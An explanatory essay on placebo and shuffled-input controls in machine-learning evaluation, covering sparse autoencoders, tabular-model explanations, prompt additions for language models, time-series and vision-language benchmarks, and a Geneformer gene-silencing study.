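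For example, one latent from the untrained version of the largest model was most active on the word "trainers", in passages about tennis coaches, medical simulators and Asics shoes. A description that mentions the word is enough to predict when the latent is active, so the latent can score well even though it responds to a spelling rather than a meaning.

Entropy can't replace the interpretability score, because the noise control also had high entropy. Only the trained model had latents with both high entropy and a high score, meaning that they responded to many different tokens but a short description still fitted them.

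### The argument that random networks keep real structure

Defenders of sparse autoencoders have not generally disputed these results. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that several interpretability researchers, including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks, consider the results valid but partly a product of the scoring pipeline. Karvonen and Marks are two of the developers of SAEBench, a standard set of tests for autoencoders. The commenter also finds it unsurprising that autoencoders learn features of the data rather than of the model.

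Heap and colleagues make a similar argument themselves. Suppose a vector x is a combination of a few directions chosen from a long list, plus a little noise. It can be written as

x = Dz + ε

where the columns of D are the directions, ε is the noise and z says how much of each direction is present, with most entries zero or close to it. If a layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

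Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The directions are different but z is the same, so an autoencoder trained on the output can find the same sparse components as one trained on the input, even though the layer has learned nothing. Language is probably sparse in this way already, since most words and topics are absent from any given passage.

Real networks aren't purely linear, so Heap and colleagues also passed word vectors and Gaussian noise through a small random network with a nonlinear layer. In both cases, autoencoders could represent the output more sparsely than the input. Random networks may therefore create some sparse structure as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues leave open whether creating or preserving structure matters more in a full transformer.

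This argument defends autoencoders better than it defends the score. It explains why latents from a random model can be readable, and it means the autoencoder may be describing that model correctly. But people usually cite interpretability scores as evidence about what a model has learned. If the text alone can produce a high score, the score can't support that claim without a comparison with a random model. The problem may be smaller for data with less of this structure. Heap and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and others on chess-playing models, where autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones.

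### Autoencoders with random parts

The opposite placebo uses a trained language model and randomises part of the autoencoder. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made three such baselines, which they call "frozen" because the random part keeps its starting values while the rest of the autoencoder trains normally.

- **Frozen decoder.** Every latent has a fixed random direction. The encoder still learns when each latent should be active.
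- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start at random and can move, but after each training step the program pulls back any whose cosine similarity with its starting direction has fallen below 0.8.
- **Frozen encoder.** A fixed random projection of the model's activity determines how strongly each latent responds. Only the activation threshold and the decoder learn.

The team compared these with fully trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. They measured explained variance and an automated interpretability score, and ran two tests of usefulness. Sparse probing picks the one latent that best separates examples of a concept, such as positive reviews, from other examples, and measures how accurately it classifies new ones. Causal editing replaces some latents for a word like "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model's output should then place Paris in Japan but still give French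 as the language spoken there.

The abstract reports that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). No single baseline achieved all three of these baseline scores. The table covers one type of autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Its results are averaged over three runs and use the better of two ways of drawing the random values.

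| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Across all models, layers and baselines, the fully trained autoencoder was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing, so "match" is too strong for many of these figures. With only three runs each, a non-significant difference isn't good evidence of equality.

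The case against sparse probing is still strong. Guessing gives 0.5, so the fully trained autoencoder gained 0.221 over chance. The three baselines achieved between 62% and 87% of that gain, with the lowest figure coming from the frozen encoder, whose latents are random projections. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary. Among 73,728 latents, a few will separate almost any two groups of texts reasonably well, and the test uses the best one it finds. Reporting the most similar pair of layers in two networks has the same problem.

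The causal editing score also has a nonzero background level, which makes some baselines look better than they are. The score averages two parts, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would get 0 for the first and 1 for the second, or 0.5 overall. One frozen decoder on Llama-3-8B had an explained variance of zero and chance-level probing, yet scored 0.485 for causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained autoencoder.

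The fully trained autoencoder in the table scored 0.220 above 0.5, compared with 0.141 for the frozen encoder and 0.054 for the frozen decoder. So the metric distinguished real directions from random ones in that layer. In the other two layers the team tested, fully trained autoencoders scored between 0.51 and 0.53, which left almost no gain for a baseline to match.

The interpretability score depends on which passages activate a latent, and the encoder determines this. A frozen or soft-frozen decoder leaves the encoder free to learn, so a score near 0.90 is unsurprising. The frozen encoder is the relevant placebo. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, whereas the fully trained autoencoder averaged 0.90. Random activation patterns did lower the score, although a remarkable number of them still had a usable description.

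Only the soft-frozen decoder came close to full training on both interpretability and causal editing, and I doubt that it is much of a placebo. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, but it can still add 0.6 times any new direction at right angles to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. It can therefore reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with a real feature, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

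Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature has practically no chance of lying within reach of any soft-frozen direction. This holds for an exact match, but a partial match may be enough for a good score. With a tighter limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of about 0.31 with a new feature, the soft-frozen version still scored 0.637 on probing and 0.681 on editing. They also found that directions in an ordinary autoencoder stay close to their random starting points early in training, when reconstruction is already close to its best. If so, the soft-frozen version may be closer to a slightly restricted ordinary autoencoder than to a placebo.

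Another possible defence is that latents represent concepts in groups, so testing them one at a time is unfair. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by giving the probe five latents instead of one. The best baseline then came within 3.0–7.9% of the fully trained autoencoder, which they count as evidence against the defence. But in five of the six comparisons, the gap was wider with five latents than with one, so learned latents seem to work together slightly better than random ones.

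### A positive control with known features

Because nobody knows the true features of a real language model, Korznikov and colleagues also ran a positive control on artificial data made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. About 20 directions were active in each example. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents, and the average number of active latents matched the data, which should have made the task easier.

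When all features were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9%. An autoencoder can therefore have high explained variance whether or not it has found the features.

In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%.

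That last figure overstates the failure, because the autoencoders mostly found the most common features. Under the distribution the team used, the most common 7–9% of features account for roughly 50–59% of all activations. An autoencoder that finds them has learned a good deal about the data, even though it has missed most of the features. The version with equally common features is better evidence against explained variance, because an autoencoder can't account for so many activations there by finding so few features.

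TopK's advantage did not appear on the real language model, where its frozen baselines were again competitive. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the advantage was an artefact of the artificial data. They may be right, but metrics that can't detect whether an autoencoder has found the true features would have missed the advantage even if it were real. They describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation rather than a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

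### Six metrics and a shuffled explanation

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, applied a placebo to explanations of models that use tabular data. Some explanation methods produce a curve for each feature, showing how the prediction tends to change with that feature's value. Others, such as SHAP and LIME, divide each prediction into contributions from the features, called attributions. Selbæk and Hammer averaged these attributions into curves as well.

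Their own metric tests whether the curves can replace the model. For a new example, they read each feature value's effect off the curves, add the effects and compare the total with the model's prediction. The score is R² on held-out data.

The placebo shuffles the values along each curve, so the effect of being 30 years old might become the effect of being 70. Each curve keeps the same set of effects but assigns them to the wrong feature values. Averaged over 13 datasets and four types of model, SHAP's R² fell from 0.798 to −0.416 and LIME's from 0.540 to −0.218. LIME fell less because its curves are flatter, so adding them up, even when shuffled, is close to predicting the average every time.

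In a second control, Selbæk and Hammer left out the explanation and built curves from the model's average prediction at each feature value. In a version of the metric that also fits a weight to each curve, these reached an R² of 0.781, compared with 0.823 for SHAP and about 0.805 for the two methods that produce curves directly. SHAP was significantly better than the control, but most of its score did not require SHAP. However, a curve of average predictions is itself a simple explanation of the model, so the control isn't an empty placebo.

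Selbæk and Hammer then used six metrics to score intact and damaged explanations. Some of the damaged explanations had shuffled curves, and others had random noise added to each curve, with a standard deviation of 0.5, 1 or 2 times that of the curve's values. The table shows how often each metric gave the intact explanation the better score, where 50% is chance.

| Metric | What it measures | Noise of 0.5 | Noise of 2 | Shuffled |
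|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Whether predictions change most when the features with the largest attributions are replaced by their averages | 94.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Selbæk and Hammer's R² | Whether the curves reproduce the model's predictions | 93.2% | 98.1% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | How much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly | 95.7% | 96.1% | 95.6% |
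| Infidelity | Whether attributions predict the effect of small random changes to the input | 75.7% | 96.2% | 34.7% |
| Sparseness | How unequal the attributions are | 36.8% | 36.4% | 29.1% |
| Complexity | How evenly the attributions are spread | 34.1% | 33.8% | 28.3% |

The first three metrics passed. The difference between faithfulness correlation and the new R² was not statistically significant, and Selbæk and Hammer don't claim that their R² is better.

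Infidelity detected added noise but usually gave shuffled curves a better score than intact ones. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that it mainly tests the size of the attributions, which shuffling preserves. That would account for a result near 50%, but not for one as low as 34.7%. The lower result may arise because each curve consists of about 20 points joined by straight lines. Neighbouring points on an intact curve have similar values, so a point between them does too. After shuffling, the neighbours are unrelated and partly cancel, which reduces the average squared value between points by about a third. Added noise makes attributions larger. If infidelity mostly penalises large attributions, it would give noisy curves worse scores and shuffled curves better ones, as it did here.

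Sparseness and complexity gave damaged explanations better scores at every level of damage. Both reward explanations that concentrate on a few features. If three features have true attributions of 4, 4 and 4, a false explanation of 10, 1 and 1 scores better on both metrics. Noise tends to make explanations more concentrated by inflating some attributions at random. It is less clear why shuffling distorted the scores even more than noise did. Neither metric uses the model's predictions, so neither could have detected that an explanation was wrong. They can still help in choosing between explanations that other tests have found to be accurate.

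Max-sensitivity doesn't use the predictions either, and it probably passed because of how the curves were damaged. Shuffled and noisy curves are jagged, so a small change in the input changes the explanation a lot. If Selbæk and Hammer had turned every curve upside down instead, the explanations would have been wrong but just as smooth, and their max-sensitivity would have stayed the same.

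## What have shuffled inputs shown about gains credited to language models?

When a language model does better with extra text in its prompt, the cause may be the text's content, but it may also be the longer prompt, the changed layout or, in some cases, a change in how the model has to answer. A content-matched placebo separates these causes by giving the model text of the same form and about the same length, with the content scrambled or taken from another example.

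The comparison needs three arms: no extra text, placebo text and real text. The gain from placebo text over no text measures the effect of form alone, and any further gain from real text comes from its content. If adding the text also changes the answer template (the fixed wording around the model's answer), the researcher needs a fourth arm with the new template and no extra text.

### Vocabulary hints for a French model

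In *Right Tool, Right Job*, Wasserman and Beauchemin (2026) trained a small language model (125 million parameters) on 92 million words of French, then gave it English questions, each preceded by a list of French–English word pairs. The lists seemed to raise accuracy by 5 to 9 points on three standard tasks.

To check this, they compared four prompts with the same French answer template. One prompt listed word pairs relevant to the question, another listed unrelated pairs, and a third paired English words with themselves.

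| Task | No list | Relevant pairs | Unrelated pairs | English–English pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 45.2% | 49.2% | 50.0% | 48.2% |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 54.0% | 54.0% | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| MNLI (implied, contradicted or neither?) | 32.2% | 35.2% | 35.2% | 34.0% |
| Mean | 43.8% | 46.1% | 46.4% | 45.4% |

Relevant pairs gained 2.33 points and unrelated pairs 2.60, so the content of the hints added nothing. Every accuracy is a multiple of 0.2%, which would fit 500 questions per task. If so, the 0.27-point difference is four BoolQ answers out of 1,500 questions in total.

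The first estimate was larger because the prompts without a list used an English answer template, while those with a list used a French one. When both used the same template, about 2 of the original 5 to 9 points remained, so the template probably accounted for the other 3 to 7.

A template can have this much influence because the scoring program picks the answer word the model gives the highest probability. Anything that makes "oui" more likely than "non" can change accuracy without any change in understanding. Another version of the model chose "non" for 97.6% of BoolQ questions. About 62% of the correct answers are yes, so a model that always said yes would probably have beaten all four arms in the table. The identical RTE scores may also mean that the model gave nearly every question the same answer.

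These low scores limit what the placebo can show. A model that can't do the task may gain nothing even from perfect hints, so the result is evidence against the reported gain but not against vocabulary hints in general. Wasserman and Beauchemin also found that retraining the model on the same sentences in a different order lowered a similar score by 4.9 points. This variation between training runs doesn't bias the comparison, because all four arms used the same trained model, but another run might give different gains.

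### Error messages for code repair

When a program written by a language model fails its tests, developers often show the model the error and ask it to try again. *Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) tested whether the content of the error helps. The main experiments used a code model with 1.5 billion parameters and 40 difficult programming tasks. Each experimental condition allowed four attempts per task, and a task counted as solved if any attempt passed the public tests.

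In the first experiment, the errors were in the prompt. In the second, İşcan trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on 1,964 examples that each paired a task and a failed program with the program's errors. İşcan trained the placebo adapter on the same examples, but shuffled the errors so that no program kept its own.

| Arm | Tasks solved, errors in the prompt | Tasks solved, errors in the training data |
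|---|---|---|
| Real errors | 10 | 8 |
| Errors from other tasks | 8 | 10 |
| Content-free text with the same layout | 12 | Not tested |
| Baseline | 7 | 8 |

İşcan set the decision rule before running the experiments. For each comparison, the researcher counts the tasks that only the real-error arm solved and subtracts those that only the other arm solved. The result then has to pass two gates:

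- **Signal gate.** Real errors must beat the baseline by at least three tasks in the prompt experiment, or four in the training experiment.
- **Content gate.** Real errors must beat every placebo by at least five tasks in the prompt experiment, or four in the training experiment.

İşcan attributes a result to the content of the errors only if it passes both gates. A result that passes only the signal gate counts as an effect of form.

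In the prompt experiment, real errors did better than the baseline by three tasks and better than errors from other tasks by two, but worse than the content-free text by two. They passed the signal gate but failed the content gate. The advantage over the baseline could easily be luck (p = 0.23), so form has no proven effect here either. In the training experiment, real errors tied with the baseline and did worse than the placebo by two tasks, so they failed both gates.

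İşcan committed in advance to treating such a result as a failure to confirm the effect, not as a refutation. A tie isn't evidence that two arms are equivalent. To show equivalence, a researcher has to decide beforehand which differences are too small to matter, then show that the whole interval for the difference lies within that range. These experiments are far too small for that, because the two arms had different results on at most eight tasks in each comparison.

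The thresholds were also demanding. Five tasks are 12.5% of the 40, and even if real errors led to five more solved tasks on average, the observed difference would fall below five nearly half the time. On a finer measure, the average share of public tests passed by the best attempt, real errors scored slightly higher than the content-free text (0.451 against 0.427), but this difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.69).

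The training experiment is narrower than the prompt experiment. It tests whether training on correctly paired errors adds anything to seeing them in the prompt, because all three arms were shown real errors on their third and fourth attempts at tasks they hadn't yet solved. Training loss fell by more than 99.6% for both adapters, so the model could learn arbitrary pairings as easily as real ones. The real adapter may also have memorised its examples, which would explain why it didn't help with new tasks.

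The pilot's content-free placebo prompt was faulty. It left out the task description along with the errors and contained a request for a function with an invented name, so almost any prompt with real errors would have outperformed it. İşcan found the fault and restored the task description before the main experiment, but the corrected placebo still didn't exactly match the real prompts in length or vocabulary.

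### Explanations written for another week

Content-matched placebos can also test text meant to help someone judge a prediction. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used a model that forecast a French household's electricity consumption for 60 weeks. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote explanations of the forecasts, based on each feature's contribution. The same two language models then estimated whether each forecast was wrong by less than 5%, 5–15%, 15–30% or more than 30%. In the placebo arm, each forecast was paired with the explanation for a different week.

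| Explanation | Judgments | Accuracy | Mean confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 0.450 | 3.81 |
| For another week | 240 | 0.458 | 3.90 |
| For the right week | 240 | 0.479 | 3.95 |

The right explanations produced 115 correct judgments, only five more than the wrong ones. Compared with no explanation, the right explanations multiplied the odds of a correct judgment by an estimated 1.24 (95% interval 0.68 to 2.28). The data are therefore consistent with both a substantial benefit and moderate harm.

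I doubt that this task could have revealed a benefit. Of the 60 forecasts, 29 were wrong by 5–15%, so a judge who always chose that category would have been right 48.3% of the time, more often than the judges were in any arm. Accuracy with real explanations also differed by almost 9 points between this experiment and an earlier one in the same paper, far more than it differed between arms, even though the judges seem to have had the same information in both. In the earlier experiment, the explanations lowered accuracy from 41.7% to 39.2%.

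Lukassen and colleagues conclude that an explanation raises confidence regardless of its content. The table gives this some support, since wrong explanations raised confidence about two-thirds as much as right ones. But the increase from wrong explanations was not quite significant (p = 0.051), and neither was the difference between wrong and right ones (p = 0.12), so content may well have some effect.

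Explanations had a clearer effect when the researchers corrupted the forecasting model's inputs and asked the judges whether each forecast was reliable. The judges recognised 30% of the unreliable forecasts without an explanation and 15% with one. On normal inputs, they correctly called 95.0% of forecasts reliable without an explanation and 98.3% with one. Explanations therefore made the judges more likely to answer "reliable" in both cases. This experiment had no placebo arm, so it can't show whether the content of the explanations reassured the judges or whether any fluent text would have done the same.

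### Language models in time-series forecasting

Some forecasting systems pass a series of past values through a language model, in the hope that training on sequences of words will also help with sequences of numbers. *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (Tan, Merrill and colleagues, 2024) compared three such systems with three simpler versions of each. One version left out the language model, and the other two replaced it with a small network component trained from random weights along with the rest of the system. For the three systems, the version with the language model came first in 0, 4 and 7 of 26 comparisons, which covered 13 datasets and two error measures. Four equally good versions would each come first about 6.5 times, so the language model seems to have harmed only one system and made little difference to the others.

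They also shuffled the order of the values in each input series. The table shows how much this increased forecasting error on two datasets, one from electricity transformers and one of weekly flu records.

| System | Transformers, with language model | Transformers, without | Flu, with language model | Flu, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-LLM | 51.8% | 56.0% | 99.0% | 76.5% |
| OneFitsAll | 62.1% | 58.6% | 86.2% | 68.9% |
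| CALF | 50.5% | 56.2% | 113.0% | 118.0% |

The systems depend on input order about as much without a language model as with one. Testing only the full systems with shuffled inputs might have led a reader to credit the language model for this dependence. Tan and colleagues conclude that language models have no special ability to represent order in these series. The electricity transformer data support this better than the flu data, where shuffling reduced two systems' accuracy more with the language model than without it.

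Later studies disagree about whether language training helps. Their placebo is usually the same network with random starting weights. *Random Initialization Can't Catch Up* (2025) reports that no amount of extra data would let such a network match one that started from language-model weights. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) reports that the two end up with similar errors. In that study, the measured benefit depended on how long the networks were trained. After 128 training steps, the error was 20.1 with language-model weights and 154.5 with random ones, but the gap had closed by step 4,096.

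The largest retest found that language models helped, mainly on unfamiliar data. Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, trained forecasting systems on 55 datasets together and tested them on 17, seven of which were new to the systems. With the language model frozen, trained weights beat random weights on all 17. But frozen random weights also did worse than no language model on all 17, so they were a poor placebo that damaged the input. Adding the trained language model lowered the error on six of the ten familiar datasets and six of the seven new ones. On NASDAQ stock prices, the mean squared error was 0.735 with the language model and 1.854 without it.

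Qiu and colleagues also gave the language model a written description of each dataset, and the forecasts were worse without it. A placebo control to test whether the description's content caused this effect would use a description of a different dataset.

### Text beside the numbers

Other systems forecast from numbers and related text, such as health statistics with reports from the same weeks. *Semantics or Structure?* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examined three of them on a benchmark with nine subject areas. Turning off the text input raised the error of TATS by 7.5% and of MM-TSFlib by 1.9%. The third system didn't benefit from its text input.

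The researchers then replaced the text with an empty string, a fixed phrase, text from another row, text on another subject, or a sentence that listed the true future values. None of these replacements changed any system's average error by more than 0.16%.

The gains came from a column of numbers. The benchmark includes a simple forecast calculated from each series' history, and TATS and MM-TSFlib both mix it into their output. In TATS, the final forecast is

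0.5 × (output of the forecasting network) + 0.5 × (simple forecast)

The switch that turns off the text also turns off this column, so using it removed two inputs, while replacing the text removed only the text's content. In MM-TSFlib, setting the column to zero and keeping the text raised the error by 1.5%, most of the 1.9% increase from turning off both. The same test is misleading for TATS, because a zero in the formula halves the forecast.

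The sentence with the future values is a positive control, and all three systems failed it. Sridhar and colleagues suggest that the systems' text encoders split numbers into fragments that don't preserve the numbers' magnitude. The experiment shows that these systems ignore their text, but the text could still contain information that a better system would use.

Real text has beaten its placebo on other data. *Fidel-TS* (2025) compares matching text, text from random time steps and no text on three datasets. Only matching text improved the forecasts, while random text did about as well as no text or slightly worse. *When Does Multimodality Lead to Better Time Series Forecasting?* (2025) suggests that text helps when it adds information missing from the series. Text helped substantially in artificial series whose trend changed just as the forecast began, where only the text gave the direction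 of the change, but text that repeated what the series already contained did not.

### Removed and altered images

On some image benchmarks, models score much higher with the image than without it. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), models answered 40–69% of the basic questions correctly with the image and only 5–9% without it. The questions were worded the same way in both conditions, so their wording can't explain the gap.

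The gap depends heavily on the questions. On the 960 questions of *HumanVQA* (2026), accuracy was 57–94% with the image and 49–60% without it. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), models still averaged about 95% on questions about ordinary scenes when noise replaced the images. They did much worse on scenes that contradicted common sense, where guessing what is usual gives the wrong answer.

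In the main benchmark of *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026), models answer whether an object, such as a baseball glove, is in the picture. All seven models fell to near chance without any image, which shows only that something in the image matters. To find out what, the researchers altered the object named in the question. The table covers questions whose correct answer was originally yes.

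| Image | Models that answered yes |
|---|---|
| Original | 93–99% of the time |
| Object blacked out along its outline | 67–94% |
| Rectangle around the object blacked out | 44–84% |
| Object replaced by an unrelated one | 27–63% (six models) |

After the replacement, the correct answer was no, so the last row is an error rate. The rate fell a long way, so the models evidently use the object, but the rest of the scene can also lead them to answer yes. A picture of a baseball player suggests a glove even if the glove is gone. The second row is harder to interpret because a black shape with the outline of a glove still looks like a glove, so this placebo keeps part of the signal. The rectangle removes more of it.

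### Form, content and answer templates

The table compares the three studies with placebo text in percentage points of accuracy or tasks solved. For code repair, it uses results from the prompt experiment.

| Placebo | Placebo minus baseline | Real minus placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated word pairs | +2.6 | −0.3 |
| Content-free text instead of errors | +12.5 | −5.0 |
| Errors from other tasks | +2.5 | +5.0 |
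| Explanations of other forecasts | +0.8 | +2.1 |

None of the studies established a benefit from content, but the results for code repair depend on the placebo. Repair seems to go worse with the real errors than with content-free text, but better than with errors from other tasks. Both differences may be due to chance, since there were only 40 tasks, but the reversal also has a plausible explanation. An error from another task can lead the model to search for a fault that its program doesn't have, while content-free text can't.

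Real input can beat mismatched input just because the wrong content does harm. A comparison with no text helps rule this out. In *Fidel-TS*, matching text beat both no text and random text, so harm from the random text can't explain the whole gain.

Content clearly helped when the input held something the model needed and couldn't get elsewhere, such as the image or the direction of a coming change. The explanations of electricity forecasts mostly restated in words the feature contributions the judges already had. The French model and the systems that ignored their text may instead have been unable to use even good content. A positive control can separate these cases. If a model given the answer in plain words still doesn't improve, the placebo comparison is weak evidence about the value of the real text.

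Answer templates need a separate check. The word lists may have changed how often the French model answered "oui", and the explanations changed how often the judges answered "reliable". In both cases, accuracy depends on how many of the correct answers are the favoured one. Reporting how often the model gives each answer in each arm would reveal this shift, and a test set with equal numbers of each correct answer would stop it from looking like an improvement.

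## What does a near-zero placebo prove?

A near-zero placebo effect is evidence against artefacts that would have survived the shuffle, such as a gain from extra columns, but not against a confound that the shuffle removes together with the signal.

Suppose a classifier diagnoses a disease from scans made at two hospitals. The disease changes the scan, which is the signal the evaluator wants to measure. But each hospital's scanner also leaves a trace in its images, and one hospital treats more ill people than the other. A good score can therefore come from three sources:

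```
signal:     disease → scan
confound:   disease ← hospital → scan
artefact:   pipeline → score
```

Shuffling the scans among the patients cuts every arrow that points to the scan, which leaves only the artefact.

For example, suppose the hospitals have equal numbers of patients, with 80% of patients ill at one and 20% at the other. The scans might reveal only the patient's hospital. Or they might contain a marker that is correct for 80% of ill people and 80% of healthy people, with no trace of the scanner. The researcher trains a new classifier for each row of this table.

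| Input to the classifier | Accuracy if scans reveal only the hospital | Accuracy if scans show the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Real scans | 80% | 80% |
| Scans shuffled among all patients | 50% | 50% |
| Hospital alone, without scans | 80% | 80% |
| Scans shuffled within each hospital | 80% | 61% |

The ordinary placebo gives 50% whether the classifier uses the marker or the hospital. The classifier that uses only the hospital is a covariate-only baseline, and its 80% accuracy means that the hospital could explain the whole score, not that it does. Only the shuffle within each hospital distinguishes the two cases. If the classifier uses the marker, this shuffle lowers its accuracy to 61% rather than 50%, because two patients from the same hospital have the same diagnosis 68% of the time.

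Both of these extra tests need a record of each patient's hospital. A new dataset can expose a confound even if nobody recorded it. At a third hospital where half the patients are ill, the scanner trace would be useless, but the marker would still be right 80% of the time.

Eggers and colleagues give a formula for how much passing a placebo test should change confidence in a study's assumptions. Let p₀ be the chance that the test fails when the assumptions hold, and p₁ the chance that it fails when they are wrong in some particular way. A pass multiplies the odds in favour of the assumptions by (1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁). If the test would catch a pipeline artefact 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. For the hospital confound, a test with an ordinary shuffle fails 5% of the time whether or not the confound exists, so a pass leaves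 the odds unchanged. Eggers and colleagues recommend the formula more as a guide to reasoning than as a calculation, since researchers rarely know p₁.

### Gene silencing and the number of cells

CRISPRi is a technique for turning down one chosen gene in living cells. *Can We Trust In-Distribution Success?* (Shoeibi and Yousefi, 2026) tests whether Geneformer, a neural network pretrained on gene activity in single cells, helps predict the strength of CRISPRi's effect.

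The main data came from the Virtual Cell Challenge, a benchmark of human embryonic stem cells in 48 batches. For each batch and silenced gene, the researchers ran the cells through the frozen network, averaged the resulting 768-number vectors, and subtracted the average for untreated cells in the same batch. The outcome was based on the Anderson–Darling statistic, which measures how much the silenced gene's own activity differs between treated and untreated cells. The training, validation and test sets covered 140, 49 and 93 genes, with no overlap.

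Shoeibi and Yousefi wrote down their hypotheses, controls, metrics and decision rules before they had the results, in an internal document that they did not publicly register. For each set of features, they compared four types of prediction model on the validation data, and they froze the best ones before scoring the test set once. They also committed to keeping the outcomes of two outside experiments hidden until the end.

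Two of the controls were placebos, and a third kept the biological data but left out the pretrained network:

- **Random features** were 768 Gaussian numbers for each row.
- **Shuffled features** were the Geneformer vectors, permuted among the rows of each dataset in both training and testing.
- **Compressed expression** was the measured activity of 2,000 genes, reduced to 768 numbers by a random projection.

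The plan allowed conclusions about the outside experiments only if Geneformer's features first beat the random features on the test set. Geneformer's features had an R² of 0.150 and the random features −0.015, a gain of 0.1645 (95% interval 0.1375 to 0.1920). Compressed expression had an R² of 0.039. Geneformer's features evidently contained something that predicted the outcome, although the interval is probably too narrow because it treats 3,972 rows from 93 genes as independent.

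The researchers then applied the trained models without adjustment to experiments on two other human cell lines, RPE1 and K562. The table gives the rank correlation between predictions and outcomes.

| Features | RPE1 | K562 |
|---|---|---|
| Geneformer | −0.139 | −0.267 |
| Compressed expression | −0.156 | −0.264 |
| Random | −0.034 | 0.032 |
| Shuffled | 0.044 | −0.004 |
| Geneformer plus size of response | −0.107 | −0.124 |

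Geneformer's predictions tended to rank the strongest effects below the weakest. The intervals for both placebos include zero in both cell lines, so the pipeline alone is unlikely to have produced the negative correlations. Compressed expression failed in almost the same way, which means the problem is not specific to Geneformer.

The last row adds four summaries of how much gene activity changed overall, such as the average and the largest change. Adding them raised the correlations by 0.032 and 0.143. Adding shuffled summaries or four random numbers instead changed the correlations by no more than 0.002. The summaries therefore passed their placebo control too, but the gains were too small to make the predictions useful.

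A much simpler baseline raised doubts about the original benchmark. On its validation set, a linear model that used only the number of cells in each group had an R² of 0.4325, compared with 0.2589 for the four summaries. Adding the summaries to the cell count raised R² by only 0.0017. The benchmark calculates the Anderson–Darling statistic from all available cells, and this statistic tends to increase with the number of cells even if the biological effect stays the same. For the outside experiments, Shoeibi and Yousefi recalculated the outcome from a fixed number of cells, and its correlation with cell count was close to zero (−0.011 and 0.035).

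The gain of 0.1645 therefore has at least two possible explanations. Geneformer's vectors may capture the biological response, or they may partly reflect how many cells went into each average. Neither placebo can distinguish between these explanations, because random and shuffled vectors are unrelated to both the biological response and a row's cell count.

The second explanation could also explain the negative correlations. An average over few cells is noisy, so it tends to lie far from the average for untreated cells. In the original benchmark, a model could learn that a distant vector means few cells and therefore a low outcome. In the outside experiments, where cell count no longer affects the outcome, a distant vector would more often mean a strong response, but the model would still predict a low outcome.

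Shoeibi and Yousefi suggest that the vectors may encode cell count, but they don't establish it. A linear model later failed to predict cell count from the vectors, with an R² of −0.015 at best. This is weak evidence against the idea, because the best result came at the edge of the range of settings tested and a linear model can't calculate a vector's length. Other differences between the experiments could also be responsible. For example, the researchers subtracted each batch's own average in the original data but one overall average in each outside experiment.

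Shuffling the Geneformer vectors among rows with similar cell counts would be a more direct test. If most of the R² remained, cell count would be the likely explanation. The study's nearest equivalent adjusted for cell count but tested a different measurement, the single largest change in gene activity. This still correlated with the outcome in the original data (0.379) and in both outside experiments (0.239 and 0.355). When the data from the outside experiments were split into fifths by cell count, the correlation was positive in every fifth. A biological signal does seem to carry over between experiments, but a much simpler measurement than Geneformer's captures it.

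### Placebos that are zero by construction

Some placebo effects are zero by arithmetic, whatever the data. Suppose we correlate a model's fixed predictions with the outcomes and average the correlation over every possible shuffle. Each prediction is paired with each outcome equally often, so the average is exactly zero even if the dataset has many leaks. The spread of the correlations can still be used to compute a p-value, but their average can only reveal a programming error.

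Opoku and Banahene (2026) use a placebo of this kind in *CleanScore* and are clear about its limits. Their method checks whether a language model does better on a benchmark question because the question's exact wording appeared in the training data. They write two new versions of each public question with the same facts and answer, then subtract the model's average accuracy on the new versions from its accuracy on the original.

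For the placebo, Opoku and Banahene take questions that were never public and pick one version at random to serve as the original. If a model answers one of three versions correctly, the gap is 1 when that version serves as the original and −0.5 when either of the others does. The three possible gaps add up to zero, as they would for any set of answers. Opoku and Banahene confirmed this on 500 random sets of answers and describe the placebo as a check on the code and scoring. It can't show whether the new versions are slightly harder than the public ones, so they estimate that separately with a bank of private questions.

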